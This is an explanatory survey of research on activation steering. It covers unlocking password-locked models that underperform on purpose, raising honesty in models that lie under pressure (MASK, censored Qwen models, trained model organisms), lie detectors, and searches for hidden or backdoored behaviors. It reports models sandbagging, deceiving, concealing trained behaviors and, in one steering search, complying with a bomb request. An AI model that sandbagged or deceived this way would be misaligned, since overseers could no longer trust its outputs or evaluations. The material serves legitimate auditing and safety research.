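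The solutions can be very different, even with only two numbers and one score. Suppose shifting the numbers by x₁ and x₂ raises the score by x₁ + 2x₂, and the target requires a rise of 10. The shifts (10, 0) and (0, 5) both hit the target exactly, although they are perpendicular. The shortest shift that hits it is (2, 4).

Activation Flow therefore needs a rule for choosing among the solutions. The exact version always takes the shortest ẋ. The version that worked best breaks the Jacobian into separate effects with the singular value decomposition:

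J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Moving one unit along the direction v₁ changes the scores by σ₁ in the pattern u₁, and the terms run from the largest effect to the smallest. Keeping only the first five gives

ẋ = Σₐ₌₁⁵ [(uₐ · γ̇)/σₐ] vₐ

The method drops the remaining directions because dividing by σₐ produces long movements when σₐ is small. Changing the scores by 1 takes a movement of 0.1 if σₐ is 10, but 10 if σₐ is 0.1. The exact version makes these long movements to fit details of the 40 questions, and those details are unlikely to matter for other questions. With only five directions, the method usually misses its targets by several points.

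The team adds the finished shift to the locked activations and uses the resulting manufactured activations in place of honest ones in the reference graft. The direction now points from the average locked activation to the average manufactured one. The team tries the graft at every layer and keeps the layer where the grafted model answers the most labeled questions correctly. They therefore use the labels both to find the shift and to choose the layer.

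### Results on six locked models

Tan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a prompt lock and a password lock. The table shows accuracy on 100 new questions after the method used 40 labeled ones. "Honest" is the same model given an honest instruction or the password, and "honest graft" is the reference graft computed from the "honest" model's activations.

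| | Locked | Honest | Honest graft | Activation Flow, five directions | Activation Flow, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt lock | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, password lock | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Llama, prompt lock | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama, password lock | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, prompt lock | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
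| Mistral, password lock | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions averaged 0.88, so steering came close without changing the weights. In Qwen, the graft has 3,584 numbers, while fine-tuning trained about 10 million. The largest shortfall was on the Mistral prompt lock, where fine-tuning reached 0.88 and Activation Flow 0.69.

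The grafts also transferred to OpenBookQA, a second set of science questions not used to fit them. Activation Flow averaged 0.68 there, compared with 0.73 for fine-tuning and 0.79 for the honest models.

Since a single graft works on so many new questions, the recovered knowledge must be the model's own. A bias toward one letter can't explain the scores, because no letter was correct on more than 32 of the 100 test questions.

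In the exact version, the shift fits the labeled questions too closely. Its grafts answered 92 percent of those questions correctly, but only 61 percent of new ones. With five directions, the figures were 84 and 85 percent. Using five directions wasn't always better, though. On three of five versions of the Qwen password lock, trained from different random seeds, the exact version did slightly better with 40 labels.

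Results become erratic with fewer labels. With four labels, accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the lock. With one label, a single step of the exact method raised accuracy on the Qwen prompt lock from 0.04 to 0.59 on average, but the result ranged from 0.01 to 0.94 depending on which question was labeled. On the Qwen password lock, a single label mostly taught the model to repeat the labeled letter. For example, if the labeled answer was C, the steered model chose C for about 65 of the 100 test questions. Even the main results come from only two sets of 40 questions per lock.

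### Two nearly perpendicular ways to open a lock

The direction that Activation Flow finds is almost perpendicular to the honest direction. Their median absolute cosine similarity was 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for a random direction. At 0.05, only 0.25% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Activation Flow found similar directions from two separate sets of 40 questions, with cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.92, so an arbitrary choice of direction does not explain why its direction is nearly perpendicular to the honest graft's. On three of the locks, the honest graft worked about equally well at the layer Activation Flow chose. Two stable, nearly perpendicular directions at the same layer therefore open the same lock, much as (10, 0) and (0, 5) reach the same target.

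Activation Flow also opened two password locks that the honest graft could not. On the Mistral lock in the table, the honest graft scored at most 0.03 at every layer. On one of the additional Qwen locks it did no better, while Activation Flow reached 0.82. Tan and colleagues had already examined the Mistral lock in their causal model. The intention and the answer both formed gradually, over about fifteen layers, and even grafting the honest coordinate at every layer tested had recovered only 16 percent of the lost accuracy.

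One likely reason for the difference is that Activation Flow follows the Jacobian, so it finds directions that later layers respond to. The honest direction reflects how locked and honest activations differ on average, whether or not later layers use that difference.

This seems to conflict with Azizi and colleagues' finding that the directions to which outputs are most sensitive should be removed from a steering vector. Activation Flow keeps similar directions and drops the others. Both results could be right if sensitive directions do harm when an averaged vector includes them by accident, but help when labels determine the sign and size of the movement. Running both methods on the same model would test this.

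The results show that control need not follow the line between the locked and honest averages, but they don't show that it needs unnatural activations. Natural activations may also vary along directions perpendicular to that line. And the honest graft copies only one coordinate of the honest state, so the full state could work even though the graft failed. Inserting the password's saved vectors, which restores the whole state, opened the Mistral password locks completely.

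### A measurement that would decide

Tan and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their shift stays near a manifold of the model's activations. They could test this on the same six models, since they know how to make each one honest. They could first record activations at the grafted layer on several thousand other questions, with and without the password or honest instruction. They could then compute each grafted activation's Mahalanobis distance from these natural activations and compare it with the distances of natural activations left out of the fit. The honest graft and random directions of the same length would be useful controls.

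If the grafted activations turned out to be unnatural, it would still be unclear whether they had to be. The method chose them from an enormous number of solutions, without any preference for natural ones. A better test would search for the most natural solution. If Σ holds the spread of natural activations in each direction, the step that hits the targets with the smallest Mahalanobis length is

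ẋ = ΣJᵀ(JΣJᵀ)⁻¹γ̇

Multiplying both sides by J gives Jẋ = γ̇, so this step satisfies the same equation as the shortest one. In the example with two numbers, suppose natural activations have a spread of 10 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. The shortest shift, (2, 4), has a Mahalanobis length of 4.0, which is far outside the usual range. The most natural shift, about (9.6, 0.2), is more than twice as long but has a Mahalanobis length of only 0.98. Tan and colleagues note that their framework allows other rules that land on the targets, but they leave these to future work. A practical version would also have to drop the weakest directions to avoid overfitting as the exact method does.

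Running this search twice would distinguish between the main views. One run would compute Σ from locked activations only, which are all a real evaluator has, and the other would add honest activations. If the first run unlocked the models, the constraint would not have prevented steering from working, even without honest data. If only the second run did, the limit would be the lack of honest data. If both failed while the unconstrained method succeeded, this would be strong evidence that some control depends on leaving the high-density region.

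### Letters and answer keys

Every test of Activation Flow so far scores a choice among four letters, and such scores can be misleading. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning* grafted one of the benchmark's circuit-broken models, and the score for the answer letter suggested that 89 percent of the lost accuracy had returned. But the model's text was often incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35 percent. The paper also trained a reinforcement lock on freely written answers instead of single letters. In three of four runs, no graft recovered the ability without harming fluency. These grafts came from honest activations, and Activation Flow could face the same difficulty because it reads and edits the scores at a single token position.

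The method also needs correct labels. Evaluators have them for school science but may not have them for the abilities they worry about most, such as research skills beyond their own. Anyone who has the labels and access to the model's internals can usually fine-tune instead, with slightly better results. Activation Flow's main advantage is that it leaves the weights unchanged and produces one direction at one layer, which researchers can examine and compare with other directions.

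Correct labels suit sandbagging, where the aim is to measure ability, but they work less well for honesty, because the model may not believe the correct answer and an honest answer to an open question is rarely a single letter.

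## Honesty from models that usually deceive

Honesty is different from correctness, so a test of honesty has to establish what a model believes before scoring its answers.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases that measure the two separately. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which supplies a reason to say something false. It might request a press statement for an organization that would benefit from a lower figure. Separately, they ask the same question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. With S for the statement under pressure and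 T for the truth, the two failures are:

lying: S ≠ B

inaccuracy: B ≠ T

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Reported lie rates ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Those models are now old, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that developers have reported MASK results for only a few newer ones.

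The usual honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so an evasive answer counts the same as a true one. A model that lies in 45 percent of cases, tells the truth in 30 percent and evades in 25 percent scores 55 percent. An edit that turned every lie into an evasion would raise the score to 100 percent, though the model would tell the truth no more often than before.

The way MASK defines belief also limits what it can show about rare honesty. If a model gave the same false answer under pressure and in neutral conversation, it would appear to believe that answer, and MASK would count it as honest. MASK records a lie only when the model answers differently in neutral conversation, so every recorded lie comes from a model that some other prompt makes honest about the same fact. Steering that succeeds on MASK has extended honesty from neutral conversation to a situation that discourages it,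 which is useful, but it hasn't created honesty where no prompt produces any.

### From one layer to many

Ren and colleagues also tried to improve honesty with representation engineering, a family of methods that work on a model's internal activations. They used LoRRA, which trains a small set of extra weights in earlier layers until later layers produce, on their own, roughly the activations that adding an honesty vector would give. LoRRA isn't steering in the sense used here, because it changes the model's weights. It also makes the natural range harder to define, since the shifted activations are natural for the retrained model even if the original never had them.

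LoRRA, which edits a model's representations, raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 13.1 points in Llama-2-13B. Adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. In 2025, the two methods were about equally effective, and neither came close to eliminating the lies.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, kept the weights fixed and spread the edit over the network. Each layer ℓ gets its own honesty direction, and the strength follows a bell curve around a central layer μ:

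α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

With σ = 4, for example, the strength is 1 at the center, 0.61 four layers away and 0.14 eight layers away. The team tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, honesty on MASK rose from 20.8 to 38.0. Results for three other models show that editing a single layer can have erratic effects.

| | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
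| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

According to the abstract, the spread edit beat both no steering and the single-layer edit in six of the seven models. According to the conclusion, it beat the single-layer edit in five. The team chose the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported averages over the whole benchmark, which may overstate how well both kinds of steering work.

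On two models, spreading the steering strength across layers in a bell curve worked better than dividing the same total evenly, at random or over a block of neighboring layers. It also worked better than LoRRA. One possible reason is that, as in locked models, later layers restore the intention to answer wrongly if an edit comes too early. Spreading the edit also makes the change at each layer smaller, which might keep activations closer to their natural range, although these changes add up in the residual stream and their total may still be large by the late layers.

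A score of 38 is still low, even if some of the remaining answers were evasions rather than lies. The model improved, but not enough for a developer to trust it.

### Steering a model that reasons about lying

The most often quoted success rate for steering strategic deception, 40 percent, is for making a model lie, while a developer who wants honesty needs the opposite. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) report it in *When Thinking LLMs Lie* for QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a vector for lying from 400 factual statements by comparing the model's activations under a prompt that threatened to delete it for telling the truth with its activations under no threat. They then asked factual questions under a prompt that left the model free to lie or not. The model never lied without steering, but with steering it lied 40 percent of the time, and another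 8 percent of its answers broke the rules of the task.

In some of these runs, the model settled on the honest answer in its written reasoning and then gave the false one. When a threat makes the model lie, it usually explains why in its reasoning. This difference suggests that the edit sometimes changed the final answer directly, without changing the decision before it, so part of the effect may differ from how the model normally deceives.

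Steering toward honesty had less effect. To test it, Wang and colleagues gave the model roles with a guilty secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and asked awkward questions, such as why inmates were getting drugs. Another model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

| | Average deception score |
|---|---|
| Free to lie or be honest | 0.70 |
| Same prompt, steered toward honesty | 0.59 |
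| Same prompt, steered away from honesty | 0.83 |
| Told to be honest, no steering | 0.53 |

The last row helps explain the second. The honesty vector was the main difference between activations under the honest instruction and under the free choice, but even the instructed model was far from honest. In one answer, the guard blamed "systemic gaps" and did not mention the smuggling. Steering covered about two thirds of the distance to these positive examples, which is consistent with their quality limiting the result. A vector built only from confessions might have done better, and such answers were possible, since steering lowered the score to 0.1 in some cases.

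### Honesty about censored subjects

Researchers can study deception without giving a model a secret to hide, because the censored Qwen3 models already deceive on some subjects. Casademunt and colleagues chose 90 questions that these models tended to answer falsely, on subjects such as the Dalai Lama and the detention of Liu Xiaobo. For each question, they collected facts from an uncensored model and had a second model check them. One such fact was that Liu was a main author of the manifesto Charter 08.

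The honesty score in the table is a rating of single answers from 0 to 100. The share of facts is based on ten pooled answers, and a fact counts if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

| | 32B model, honesty score | 32B model, share of facts | 8B model, honesty score | 8B model, share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43 | 69% | 17 | 26% |
| Sixteen example answers in the prompt | 66 | 86% | 26 | 50% |
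| Completing plain text, without chat formatting | 63 | 85% | 35 | 61% |
| Steering | 60 | 85% | 26 | 40% |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | 55 | 86% | 26 | 42% |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | 53 | 77% | 23 | 37% |
| Instruction to be honest | 52 | 76% | 20 | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated honest answers | 52 | 77% | 40 | 73% |
| Uncensored model, for comparison | 94 | 98% | 94 | 98% |

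Casademunt and colleagues recommend example answers, plain-text completion and fine-tuning as the most reliable methods across both models. They don't include steering, though it came third on the larger model, ahead of fine-tuning. On the smaller model, fine-tuning did much better than steering. It lowered the share of facts that the model mostly contradicted from 44 to 20 percent, while steering lowered it only to 37 percent.

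Plain-text completion works by having the model write as a different character. The prompt describes a conversation with a censored AI, quotes its evasive reply, and ends with "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. Example answers work partly by making the conversation longer, since examples of ordinary chat also helped. Both methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 83 with plain-text completion and to 77 with example answers. The team did not steer the larger models because of their size.

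For the question of constraints, the success of these prompts matters more than the ranking. By default, the models give honest answers on censored subjects only some of the time or not at all, but they often give them under other prompts. Prompts can therefore produce the activations behind honest answers, and a researcher could include those activations when fitting a constraint.

Adding random noise to the activations did little in the steering tests, so the gains came from the direction of the push, not just from disturbing the activations. The team considered strengths of only 1 and 2, because stronger steering started to spoil the text. A method that repairs unnatural activations is supposed to remove this limit, so the censored models are a good place to try one.

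The scores measure correctness, so they penalize a model for any fact it never learned. There is separate evidence that the models know when they are wrong. When the researchers showed the larger model its own answers as if another model had written them, it sorted true from false with a balanced accuracy of 86 percent, against 92 percent for the uncensored model. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on true and false answers, so guessing gives 50 percent.)

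### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Anthropic, November 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 32 model organisms with different kinds of dishonesty. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the best single method was fine-tuning on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent. Fine-tuning combined with prompting reached 65 percent, a figure sometimes reported for fine-tuning alone. Honesty steering vectors did worse than prompting and fine-tuning.

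Fine-tuning may do better partly because it can change how the whole network responds to thousands of situations, whereas a steering vector makes one fixed change. But steering did better on the censored 32-billion-parameter model, so the result may depend on how well the researchers built the vector.

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* makes that argument at length in a reply that attributes the weak results to poor training pairs and badly chosen layers. It builds on a paper from the same project, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), and mainly uses Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, had the model answer each under an honest and a malicious system prompt, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier gives a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest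 and dishonest activations.

They compared three ways of using the direction. Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token. Target steering moves only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary, placing them at a set point among the honest activations. Mirror steering also moves only those tokens, but each in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the target at 2, target steering moves tokens at −3 and −0.1 to 2, while a full reflection moves them to 3 and 0.1.

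The table shows honesty on MASK and how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's.

| | Honesty on MASK | Preferred on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6 | 50% (by definition) |
| Fixed steering | 77.1 | about 9% |
| Target steering | 81.2 | about 9% |
| Mirror steering | 75.5 | about 42% |

These are the largest gains from honesty steering so far. Target steering removed about 60 percent of the dishonesty, compared with roughly 15 percent for steering in Anthropic's study. But it severely reduced the quality of ordinary answers, which only mirror steering came close to preserving. For a developer, the 75.5 with mirror steering is probably the better result.

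A model that passes 81.2 percent of tests is still not reliably honest. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing twenty in a row would be 1.6 percent with steering, up from about 4 in a million without it.

Target steering damages ordinary answers because Llama's activations on everyday requests lie close to the boundary or on the dishonest side, although nothing dishonest is going on. The rule meant to limit steering therefore moves them to the honest set point unnecessarily. This happens because the 50 scenarios behind the rule contained honest and malicious answers but apparently too little of the neutral text that makes up most of a model's work.

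The same vector also worked in settings unlike the one that produced it. In the game Among Us, impostors have to deceive the other players. Using target steering to make the impostors more honest raised the other players' win rate from 49 to 95 percent, and mirror steering raised it to 80 percent. Steering also raised the MASK scores of Llama models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, from 46.2 to 79.4. Their rate of misaligned answers fell less, from 40.7 to 24.2 percent, so more honest answers didn't restore good behavior in general.

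The most relevant test used AuditBench, in which an investigating AI tries to discover a behavior that a fine-tuned model has learned to hide. Steering raised the discovery rate from 42–44 percent to 83–91 percent. The honesty vector came from the original Llama, before it was trained to conceal anything. This suggests that when a deceptive model supplies no honest activations, they could come from an earlier version of the same model that was not trained to deceive. The researchers estimate a chance of about 60 percent that such vectors would still work after realistic fine-tuning, because the changes in these tests were small compared with a full course of training.

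### Whether trained liars believe otherwise

Failing to make a model honest counts against steering only if the model believed something other than what it said. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute question whether this is true of many models trained to lie. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might also have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to produce the sentence by reflex, without any belief. The model is lying only in the first case, and only then can it become honest by saying something else.

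Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. Their creators had usually checked that the behavior appeared, but not that the model held a contrary belief. Many of these organisms are versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Even before it is trained as a model organism, Llama-3.3-70B falsely reports having hidden goals, concealing things or gaming evaluations on 17 to 27 percent of yes-or-no questions about them.

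If a model organism answers honestly 27 percent of the time, and 40 percent of its remaining answers come from sincere error or reflex rather than deception, a perfect honesty method could raise the score only to 27 + 0.6 × 73, or about 71 percent. A score of 65 percent would then look like a partial failure but be close to the best possible. Nobody knows what share of the remaining answers in Anthropic's suite come from sincere error or reflex.

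*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports similar evidence from mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning. This training usually had nearly the same effects elsewhere as training on true reasoning. Even training on false statements that contradicted the models' knowledge led to little dishonesty on unrelated matters. If deception in such models is a collection of local habits, one honesty vector may have no general disposition to reverse.

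The objection doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. MASK counts a statement as a lie only after checking that the model holds a consistent belief, and when the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 84 percent of the time. The censored models sometimes state the facts they usually deny. In these cases, if honesty doesn't improve, it is reasonable to blame the method.

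Missing beliefs also can't easily explain why steering did worse than fine-tuning in Anthropic's comparison. They limit how much honesty any method can produce, but Anthropic tested both methods on the same models. The fine-tuning data had nothing to do with the hidden facts, so the extra honesty it produced must have drawn on something already in the models.

The AuditBench result is also a partial answer. If steering lets an investigator identify most of the hidden behaviors, the models must contain information about them. But this information isn't quite belief, because a model could have a trained habit and an internal trace of it without representing its denial of the habit as false. A vector that makes a model more likely to confess could also produce false confessions, which is a particular worry with Llama-3.3-70B.

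To be confident that their test models were lying, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism reasons openly about its secret but denies it in its answers. One believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly about the user's gender, it says it has no information. The translation is important evidence that the model holds this belief, because it relies on the belief in a task that never mentions the user's gender.

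The researchers used these organisms to test lie detectors, not steering. Two detectors that used activations had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, and one that used the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions scored 0.50. The same detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. A judge given the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected organisms whose beliefs show up in that reasoning. Anthropic found a similar weakness in August 2026. Detectors fine-tuned on models' own lies did barely better than simple prompting on new kinds of lie.

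This is hard to reconcile with the claim that one honesty direction survives fine-tuning. If training a model to lie leaves the direction in place, a detector built on prompted lies should still work. The two studies used different organisms and base models, so their results may not conflict. A direction might also influence a model's answers without distinguishing its lies from its honest statements, much as a direction can detect falsehoods without correcting them. Steering the 13 verified organisms with vectors from the original Qwen models would show whether the direction survives in models known to believe something other than what they say.

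Proving that a model secretly believes something other than what it says means detecting its lie, so researchers can only verify liars that reveal themselves somewhere. Smith and Chughtai (2025), who describe problems with existing tests of deception, repeat the common argument that a capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behavior. Steering results for such a model would be equally hard to interpret, because nobody could tell whether a reassuring answer meant that steering had worked or was another lie.

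### How close these edits stayed to natural activations

The published results for depth-wise steering, the censored models and the reasoning model include no measurement of how far the edited activations were from natural ones. Neither do the results in *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, and the available summary of Anthropic's study doesn't mention one. This evidence therefore shows that steering can make models more honest, but not whether the successful edits stayed in the high-density region or whether the failures came from leaving it.

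Target steering comes closest to keeping the model within its natural activations, because it places the edited activation among those from honest responses. But like the reference graft, it sets only one coordinate, so the activation as a whole may still be unnatural.

The team also measured how probable the steered text was according to the unsteered model, which led to the same choice of steering strength as the judge's scores did. Probable text suggests that the edit did little damage, but it can't replace measuring the activations, because different activations can produce the same text. An honest confession from a model that usually deceives may also be improbable even if the activations behind it are natural.

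## Behavior that is hidden and behavior that is missing

Censored models can often state a fact they usually deny, and locked models answer well when the prompt contains a password. These models have abilities they don't usually show. If a model lacks an ability altogether, a steered answer can still be right, but only because the edit supplied the answer.

A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, enough in principle to store the correct letters for 32,768 four-choice questions. If a steered model does well on the questions used to build its vector, the answers may therefore have come from the vector, so success on new questions is much better evidence of the model's ability.

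Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the edit may have missed it or damaged it.

### Personality traits and public figures

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors. They added difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behavior. The prompts told the same model which role to play.

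| | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering adjusts dispositions but can't inject knowledge. A disposition affects how the model says almost anything, so one vector may be enough to control it. Playing Marie Curie requires many separate facts, such as her discovery of radium, and they think a vector doesn't activate these facts unless the context already contains them.

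The word "inject" is misleading here. The unsteered Llama scored 89.1 on public figures after a short role instruction, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed. Steering failed to bring out hidden behavior, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether steering could add missing behavior.

The gap may have other causes besides a lack of access to facts. Steering badly damaged the answers in general, lowering average coherence from about 88 to 49.3 and relevance to the question from about 80 to 44.0. A rambling answer can still sound neurotic, but it probably won't be a good imitation of Marie Curie. The damage may even have helped steering on inventing facts, one of the misalignment behaviors, where it beat prompting by more than 60 points. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, and they acknowledge that other layers might work better for the behaviors that failed.

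They found no easy way to predict which behaviors would respond to steering. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with success (−0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai tested a signal-to-noise ratio that predicted success much better, but their test used multiple-choice questions.

A direct test of missing behavior needs two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have learned the relevant material. If steering works on both copies, the learning wasn't necessary. If it works only on the copy that learned the material, steering must depend on what that copy learned.

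### Steering toward one habit and getting another

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Behavioral Couplings*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two habits. The characters included Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships, Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer, who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After this training, the model still showed almost no sign of either habit when asked ordinary questions.

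The researchers then computed a steering vector for the first habit only. For Acaciawl, they compared activations from answers that favored owls with those from answers that favored another animal, such as eagles. Adding the vector made the model favor owls, but the model also began to name the acacia as its favorite tree. The table shows how often the second habit appeared at the best combination of layer and strength for each kind of steering.

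| | Acaciawl: acacias | Quanquer: conquest | Ducky: ending friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the documents, no steering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained, steered toward the first habit | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Trained, steered with the overlap removed | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Trained, prompted to show the first habit | 56% | 47% | 45% |

When the team steered a copy of Qwen that had not been trained on the documents, the second habit did not appear. Steering can produce strange behavior for reasons unrelated to the documents. For example, strong steering might make any model talk about conquest, or every model trained on web text might already link owls with acacias. In either case, the control copy should have shown the second habit too. It did not, which is good evidence that the documents created the link.

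The vector itself could still have carried the second habit. A trained model that is prompted to love owls also tends to love acacias, so a vector computed from its activations might point partly toward acacias. To check this, the researchers computed a separate vector u for the second habit and removed that direction from the original vector v:

v′ = v − [(v · u) / ‖u‖²] u

The new vector is perpendicular to u, yet it brought out the second habit about as often. Simple overlap therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some overlap could remain, because one average direction may not capture everything the model uses to represent a habit.

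These figures are less precise than they look. The team used ten questions per habit and always took the most probable token, so 90 percent probably means nine answers out of ten. The effect appeared only in limited ranges of layers and steering strengths.

The control copy could presumably show the second habit, since any capable chat model can say that it likes acacias if told to, but lacked the link between the two habits. The experiment therefore distinguishes a disposition planted by training from an absent one, but doesn't show what steering does when a skill is missing. The trained copy didn't show the second habit by default, but prompts brought it out, as steering did. Steering therefore didn't need to leave the range of natural activations to produce the habit, though Hahm and colleagues didn't measure whether it left that range.

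Such links might offer a way to produce behavior for which there are no examples. If honesty is linked to some trait that a deceptive model does show, steering toward that trait might make the model more honest. Finding the right trait would be the hard part. When the team used fine-tuning instead of steering, training the model on the first habit brought out the second in 49 to 93 percent of answers, while training on a similar habit, such as a love of eagles, did so in at most 10 percent.

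Two behaviors can also become linked through a third. The team added documents about a new character who shared Ducky's dislike of human friendships and also recommended whisky. Fine-tuning the model to explain science like a rubber duck then made it recommend whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document mentioned both habits. Someone looking for hidden behavior might not guess such a link in advance.

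### Searching without a target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, describe a search that doesn't require anyone to name the behavior. It looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, a simple version of the problem is

maximize Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

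where zₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t with the vector added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step to increase the sum. It then repeats the process, often requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The method assumes that networks dampen most random pushes, so a short vector that has a large effect many layers later probably points in a direction that the later layers use. The length R has to be chosen carefully, because a vector that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish.

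For a very small R, the best θ is the direction to which the later layers are most sensitive, the top singular vector of their Jacobian. Mack tried the first few of these directions on one prompt, and none had an interesting effect at any vector length. The useful vectors seem to depend on how the network responds to a moderate push, perhaps because the push has to cross a threshold before the model switches to another behavior.

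Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt, a request for instructions to make a bomb. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, and two led it to comply.

In a smaller Qwen model, 7 of 32 vectors made the model write out its reasoning on an arithmetic problem. One of the seven raised accuracy on new problems from 11 to 63 percent. The vector can't have contained the new answers, and the search did not reward correct arithmetic. Picking one vector out of 32 adds at most 5 bits of information, so the ability must have come from the model. Whether the ability was hidden or missing depends on whether the model is allowed to write out the steps, since it could often solve these problems that way but seldom in one step.

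Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, speeds up the search by fitting a small network to the effects of many possible edits at once. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it finds 512 vectors in about 30 seconds. In a password-locked model, the best vector raised accuracy on a set of math problems from 3 to 23 percent, about a third of the model's accuracy with the password. The best grafts recover much more, but this search used neither the password nor honest activations. An evaluator would still need some correct answers to recognize the best vector.

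*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that the search isn't guaranteed to find any particular behavior. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

A wrong answer from a steered model is also weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. One of the vectors from the bomb prompt made Qwen-14B-Chat treat ordinary questions as questions about the game Minecraft. Asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model, asked how to do it in Minecraft, correctly recommended bones. Steering had brought out the Minecraft context but disrupted the model's knowledge of the game, and the same may have happened with Bas and Novak's public figures.

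### Whether the search should stay on the manifold

The search doesn't force activations to stay natural, which led to a debate on the forum where Mack published the method. One commenter objected that the vectors may show how a network can be made to work, not how it works now. The commenter compared this to changing a computer program's memory while it runs, which can make the program execute code it would otherwise have skipped. That code is part of the program but doesn't help explain its ordinary output. Similarly, a vector could activate parts of a network that no normal input uses, a problem that Grant and colleagues later called pernicious divergence.

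The commenter considered allowing only edits along directions in which a prompt's own activations vary. But such edits could still exaggerate a feature or put information where it doesn't belong. Another idea was only to remove things from an activation and never add them, but removal can add something new. Suppose an activation is b, a vector of length 1, and d is a perpendicular direction of the same length that the network never uses. Removing the direction u = (b − d)/√2 gives

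b − (b · u)u = b − ½(b − d) = ½b + ½d

The result contains d, although the edit only took something away.

The opposing argument is that a search limited to observed activations would miss the behaviors that auditors most need to find. A backdoor, for example, is a behavior that someone has trained a model to show only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If no prompt in the auditor's data contains the trigger, the activations may have no component along the direction that represents the trigger. Edits built from the directions in which those activations vary then have no component along it either, so the search can't push the model toward the backdoor that way.

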